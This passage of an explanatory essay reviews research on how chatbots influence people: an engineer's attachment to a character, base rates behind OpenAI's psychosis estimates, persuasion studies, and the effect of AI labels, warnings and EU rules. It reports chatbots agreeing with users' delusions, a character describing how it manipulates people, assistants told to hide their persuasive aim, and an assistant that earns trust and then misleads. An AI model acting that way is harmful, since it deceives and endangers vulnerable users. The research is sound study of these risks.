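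Doctors can give advice before this question is settled. Østergaard argues in the university's report that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Asking these patients about their chatbot use is a reasonable precaution, because it takes little time and a worsening psychosis can be disastrous.

### An engineer and a chatbot character

People can be strongly influenced without being psychotic. In January 2023, a software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years published an account of how he became attached to a chatbot character within days. *Mind Hacked by AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, later presented his account as a cautionary tale.

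He had thought of language models as stupid autocomplete programs. Out of curiosity, he created a character called Charlotte, described in one line as an advanced AI offering "the ultimate GFE" (girlfriend experience). He expected shallow flattery but got philosophical discussions and sarcastic replies to his jokes. Soon he was chatting for hours without a break and enjoying it more than talking to almost anyone he knew.

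He knew throughout that Charlotte was software, but he reasoned that a human personality is also a kind of character, one that runs on a brain, so either both of them existed or neither did. When the character asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment, he felt he was in the wrong. He began planning how to train another model on their conversations so that Charlotte would have a lasting memory. His attachment broke when he restarted the chat with the same description and the character cheerfully explained how she manipulated people.

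The account shows that technical knowledge doesn't always protect people, even from a model older than GPT-4. The engineer's explicit reasoning justified his feelings instead of checking them, so both failed together, as pessimists about human judgement expect. He also did part of the persuading himself. When a reply made no sense, he had the program generate another until he got a clever one, then credited the good replies to Charlotte's personality and blamed the bad ones on the software. He was in effect selecting replies by hand, as Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did automatically.

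He was also depressed at the time and had just come out of a relationship, so the same conversations might have had little effect on him a year earlier. A reader who tried his one-line description on a different chatbot got dull replies. Another, who read one of his transcripts, objected that he changed the subject whenever the character contradicted itself. He wrote about the experience because it was remarkable, and people who made a similar character and got bored had no reason to write about it. One account can show that such an attachment is possible, but not how common it is or which part of the experience produced it.

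Nobody had chosen the conclusion in advance, so his case doesn't meet the earlier definition of hackable reasoning, even though he described his brain as "hacked". The delusions in the Claude study don't meet it either, because users generally brought the belief and Claude agreed with it. These cases show that a chatbot can take part in extreme changes of belief, but not that an operator could pick a belief in advance and produce such a change in a particular person.

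### The arithmetic of rare events

If a chatbot has a billion weekly users, a problem that affects one user in 100,000 affects 10,000 people a week. A chatbot could therefore be very safe by the standards of an ordinary trial and still have thousands of users in trouble.

The best-known company figures are much higher than one in 100,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million users is 560,000 people. However, a detection system identified these users from their messages, and no doctor had examined them.

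When a condition is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every million users are in a psychotic or manic state, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flagged users would be ill, and the company would report a rate about eleven times the true one. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI makes the same point about its own estimate and warns that small changes in measurement can alter it a lot.

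Even a perfect count would not show how many people chatbots had made ill. Roughly 26 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year. Among a billion people, that would be 260,000 a year, or 5,000 a week. Many more users will already have had a psychotic illness for years. So we would expect a large weekly count for a chatbot with a billion users even if it were harmless.

It is also compatible with a harmful one. If chatbots raised the number of first episodes by 10%, they would cause 500 extra cases a week, and nobody could tell these from the other 5,000 by reading the conversations. Adding up the weekly counts also wouldn't show how many people were affected over a year, because 10,000 affected users every week could be 520,000 different people or the same 10,000 throughout.

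Estimating a causal effect requires comparing similar people with different exposure. A company releasing a less agreeable version of its chatbot could do this by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of 20 million users. If the old version produced severe problems in 2 users per 100,000 and the new one in 1, the company would expect about 200 cases in the group using the old version and 100 in the other, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. False alarms would make the difference harder to detect, but they would be about equally common in both groups unless the new version also changed how people write. Linking the results to health records, with users' consent, would show whether fewer people had become ill or people had only stopped telling the chatbot about their illness.

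## Who is more easily influenced, and which protections work

Researchers can still only roughly predict which people a chatbot will influence most, so most of the protections they have tested are meant for everyone. With more accurate predictions, developers could limit protections to those people.

### Traits and opinion change

In spring 2025, the Talk2AI project had 770 Italian adults talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person one of four models, such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7, and one subject (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) for all four weeks. Every conversation lasted ten turns. Beforehand, participants filled in questionnaires about their personality and trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated on a 100-point scale how much the conversation had changed their views.

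Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, trained a program to predict these ratings from 58 facts about each person and conversation. It accounted for 34% of the variation in reported opinion change, compared with 17% for a simpler statistical model. Its typical error was about 25 points, compared with about 31 for guessing the average rating every time. The 34% may be too high, because each person contributed four conversations. Unless the researchers kept all four out of the training data when testing the program on that person, it could have scored better partly by recognising people it had already seen.

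Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much change people reported. Agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change, as did people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking.

The title of *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the paper's evidence. The study had no control group, and it measured how much people felt they had changed without checking whether their positions had moved. The chatbots also had no position to argue for. Their hidden instructions were to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument, keep their replies short and not let the participant change the subject. Someone who reported a large change may have given up a view, corrected a mistake or just learned something. Most people who began very confident in their original arguments stayed so from week to week.

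The sample also probably leaves out people who find chatbots tedious, because only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations.

### People who enjoy thinking

The result on need for cognition suggests that careful thinking may not protect people from influence, although need for cognition measures how much people enjoy thinking rather than how well they do it. People who enjoy thinking may follow a chatbot's reasoning further than people who skim it, and so find more in it to accept. They may also have changed their views for good reasons, since the chatbots were looking for flaws in their arguments.

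Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found the opposite. Participants answered 30 questions with definite answers, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be at the same size. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, which argued for a right or a wrong answer, and answered again. In three experiments with American students, participants who scored one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded.

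This is better evidence about resistance, because Jones and colleagues recorded whether people switched answers rather than relying on people's impressions. But the effect is small, and it doesn't show that keen thinkers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they could have resisted both. The two results may be compatible. Someone who likes thinking might resist a wrong answer to a physics puzzle, which they can work through alone, and still report learning a lot from a critic of their views on climate change.

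### Knowledge and confidence

Knowledge gives people only limited protection. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers before the conversation, but the assistant persuaded them just as easily. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Eder et al., 2026), which reports an experiment on investment advice, found that people were influenced more if they knew less about the topic or had less cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer. Participants readily noticed that the AI was fitting its argument to their personal circumstances, but noticing this did little to make them resist. They could also doubt parts of an argument and still follow its recommendation.

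Understanding AI may help people resist its influence, but their own ratings of that understanding are a poor guide to how well they resist. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated their AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more. The researchers note that earlier work using objective tests found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI.

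How sure someone is of a particular answer seems to matter more than any of these traits. Jones and colleagues estimate that when people started with the right answer, an assistant arguing for a wrong one persuaded 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made less difference when people started with a wrong answer. An assistant arguing for the right one persuaded 83% of those who were 50% confident and 77% of those who were 90% confident. Arguing for the right answer therefore gave the assistant almost no advantage with unsure people and a moderate one with confident people.

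This is only somewhat reassuring, because people are most likely to consult a chatbot when they are unsure. High confidence was also a weak sign of being right, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Labels that identify the author

The simplest protection, labelling a message as written by AI, did not measurably weaken the message's effect in an experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise with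 an AI label differed from the rise without a label by 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way.

Of the readers who saw a label, 92% believed it. The AI label also gave many of them new information, since only 31% of readers without a label guessed that an AI had written the message. Readers still didn't treat AI authorship as a reason to reject the argument.

People can rate a message lower and still be influenced by it just as much, so some earlier studies that seemed to show that AI labels work may only show that labels lower ratings. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels make content seem less accurate but have few broader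 effects.

Evidence is mixed on whether other information about the speaker affects persuasion. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that a model's apparent national origin makes no difference. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people in which a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human.

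AI labels work better on images than on written arguments. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a label on an AI-generated image lowered belief in what the image implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence that something happened, so learning that an AI made it removes the reason to believe it. Learning that an AI wrote an argument for importing cheaper medicines doesn't change how good the argument is.

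### Notices of intent and warnings

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared labeling a chatbot as an AI with also disclosing its purpose. One group saw a prominent message that they were talking to an AI. A second group saw the same message and a warning that the chatbot would try to change their opinion. The warning also told them which position it would argue for and showed its actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. A control group saw neither the message nor the warning.

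*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained in a few sentences that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the chatbot usually argued against their view.

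The third kind of warning was about party politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as rent control. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to change their minds. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

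| What people learned | Study | Opinion change without it | Share of the change that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | about 10 points | about 100% |
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points | about 100% |
| The chatbot intends to persuade, and how | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points | 50% |
| Models can be told to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 8.4 points | 52% |
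| ChatGPT is biased against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 1.2 points on a 0–4 scale | 72% |

People who saw the notice of intent wrote slightly more messages than the control group and said they had argued more against the chatbot in their heads, so the notice did not work by driving people away. However, participants had to complete at least two turns, while voters who saw such a notice from a real campaign could leave immediately. Because the notice combined several pieces of information, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

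Orchinik and Rand's result is more useful in practice, because their warning didn't mention the particular chatbot's aim. In the Grok experiment, they also told some participants which side the chatbot would argue for, and this made no clear difference. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, although the first result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the remaining change may not have been persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. If so, the warning prevented more than half of the real persuasion.

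A longer lesson may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 participants spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training, choosing the next word or the reply that people would rate more highly. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without a good reason, or recommended a hotel.

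The lesson reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%. In the control group, 32.4% of people gave money to the chatbot that had no good reason to ask for it, so the lesson would lower that share by about 10 percentage points, to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be almost nothing. Participants also knew that the money was imaginary. It is unclear why the lesson worked, because it raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but these ratings did not predict who resisted.

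### Why some warnings fail

These results seem to conflict with the failure of warnings about biased writing assistants. Part of the explanation is that the messages gave people different information. In the Bayesian example, a convincing argument is weak evidence if it comes from a source that would argue for the same conclusion whether or not it was true. A notice of intent helps a reader identify such a source, but a label such as "written by AI" doesn't, since an AI can be honest or not. In the chatbot experiment the label was even less informative, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

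But this can't explain everything, since people who used the writing assistant also learned that it was biased. The task probably matters too. Someone in a conversation can respond to a warning by arguing back, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that participants who had seen the strongest warning wrote more, and more argumentatively. Someone writing an essay is busy with their own sentences and has nobody to argue with. Researchers could test this explanation by giving Orchinik and Rand's warning to people who use a biased writing assistant.

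Telling participants the chatbot's aim also did not detectably reduce the effect of the conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories, but that experiment could have missed even a large reduction. Warnings may also do less when the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, as it is for most conspiracy theories.

### Resistance to accurate information

A warning could backfire by making people reject true claims as well. The study by DiGiuseppe and Robison measures this effect most clearly, because their chatbot was instructed to be truthful and argued for what most economists believe. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants completely gave up their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. So about one in eight people who saw that warning kept a mistaken belief that the chatbot would otherwise have corrected.

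Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on a chatbot that was correcting mistakes. They found that people's general trust in AI hardly fell, and they suggest that the protection was therefore at least partly specific to political persuasion. But general trust is a poor substitute for testing this directly. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, general trust fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation, yet accurate arguments lost more than a quarter of their effect.

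Fan and colleagues' lesson seems to have had a similar drawback, since it reduced giving to Save the Children as well as to the chatbot that had no good reason to ask for money. But people who had taken the lesson rated the hotel assistant as more truthful than the others did, which suggests that they hadn't become suspicious of everything, though it doesn't show that they made better decisions.

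Whether a general warning does more good than harm therefore depends on how often people meet misleading chatbots. Suppose the warning halves the effect of every argument, and nine in ten conversations are honest. It would prevent nine useful changes of mind for each harmful one. That might still be worthwhile if the harmful ones were much worse, for example if they cost people their savings. Scott Alexander accepted a larger loss of the same kind when he decided to ignore good arguments about ancient history.

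Instructions that make the chatbot itself more accurate avoid this problem. In the conspiracy experiments, such instructions made its arguments for false theories less persuasive but left its arguments against them about as persuasive as before.

### Finding out whether the chatbot was right

People can also learn which assistants to trust if they find out afterwards whether the advice was correct. Jones and colleagues tested this with an assistant that argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, or for the wrong answer in all four. They told some participants the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer to a question that participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how often participants switched to the wrong answer.

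| The assistant's earlier record | Participants learned the correct answers | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted a consistently wrong assistant about as much as a consistently right one (the difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance). With feedback, they became much more selective, but also more vulnerable to an assistant that had been right until then, because they now had proof of its record. This is the danger described earlier, in which an assistant earns trust on questions users can check and then misleads them on others.

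An operator may not need to earn this trust. In a further experiment with GPT-5, the assistant persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, when it had no track record, while human advisers persuaded 50%. People's trust in the assistant mostly started high and fell when they saw it make mistakes, so little would reduce that trust where nobody can check its answers.

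### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also requires organisations that publish certain AI-generated content to label it. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, two US bills introduced in 2023 would have created similar rules, but Congress did not pass them.

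Article 5 of the Act bans the harmful use of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans harmful exploitation of people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Neither article plainly requires a chatbot to reveal that it is trying to persuade. A campaign could say its chatbot is an AI, have it use mostly true facts, hide its purpose, and still comply with Article 50. Article 5 might apply, but someone would have to show that the chatbot impaired people's judgement and was likely to cause significant harm. That would be difficult if the chatbot shifted opinions on housing policy by a few points.

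The experiments give little reason to rely on AI labels to limit persuasion by text, though labels remain useful for images and for people who would rather avoid AI content. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest instead following the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsor and explain how they target people. A similar rule for chatbots would require operators to disclose what a chatbot is meant to achieve.

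Campaigns would have a reason to avoid such a rule, because participants who saw the notice of intent found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The rule would also need inspections, because a dishonest operator could lie about the campaign's purpose. A covert foreign operation would ignore the rule.

A school, a browser or an election authority could provide a general warning, so it does not depend on the operator's honesty. But Orchinik and Rand showed people their warning immediately before the conversation and measured opinions immediately after. They did not test whether people would still remember the warning a month later, or pay attention to it after seeing it a hundred times.
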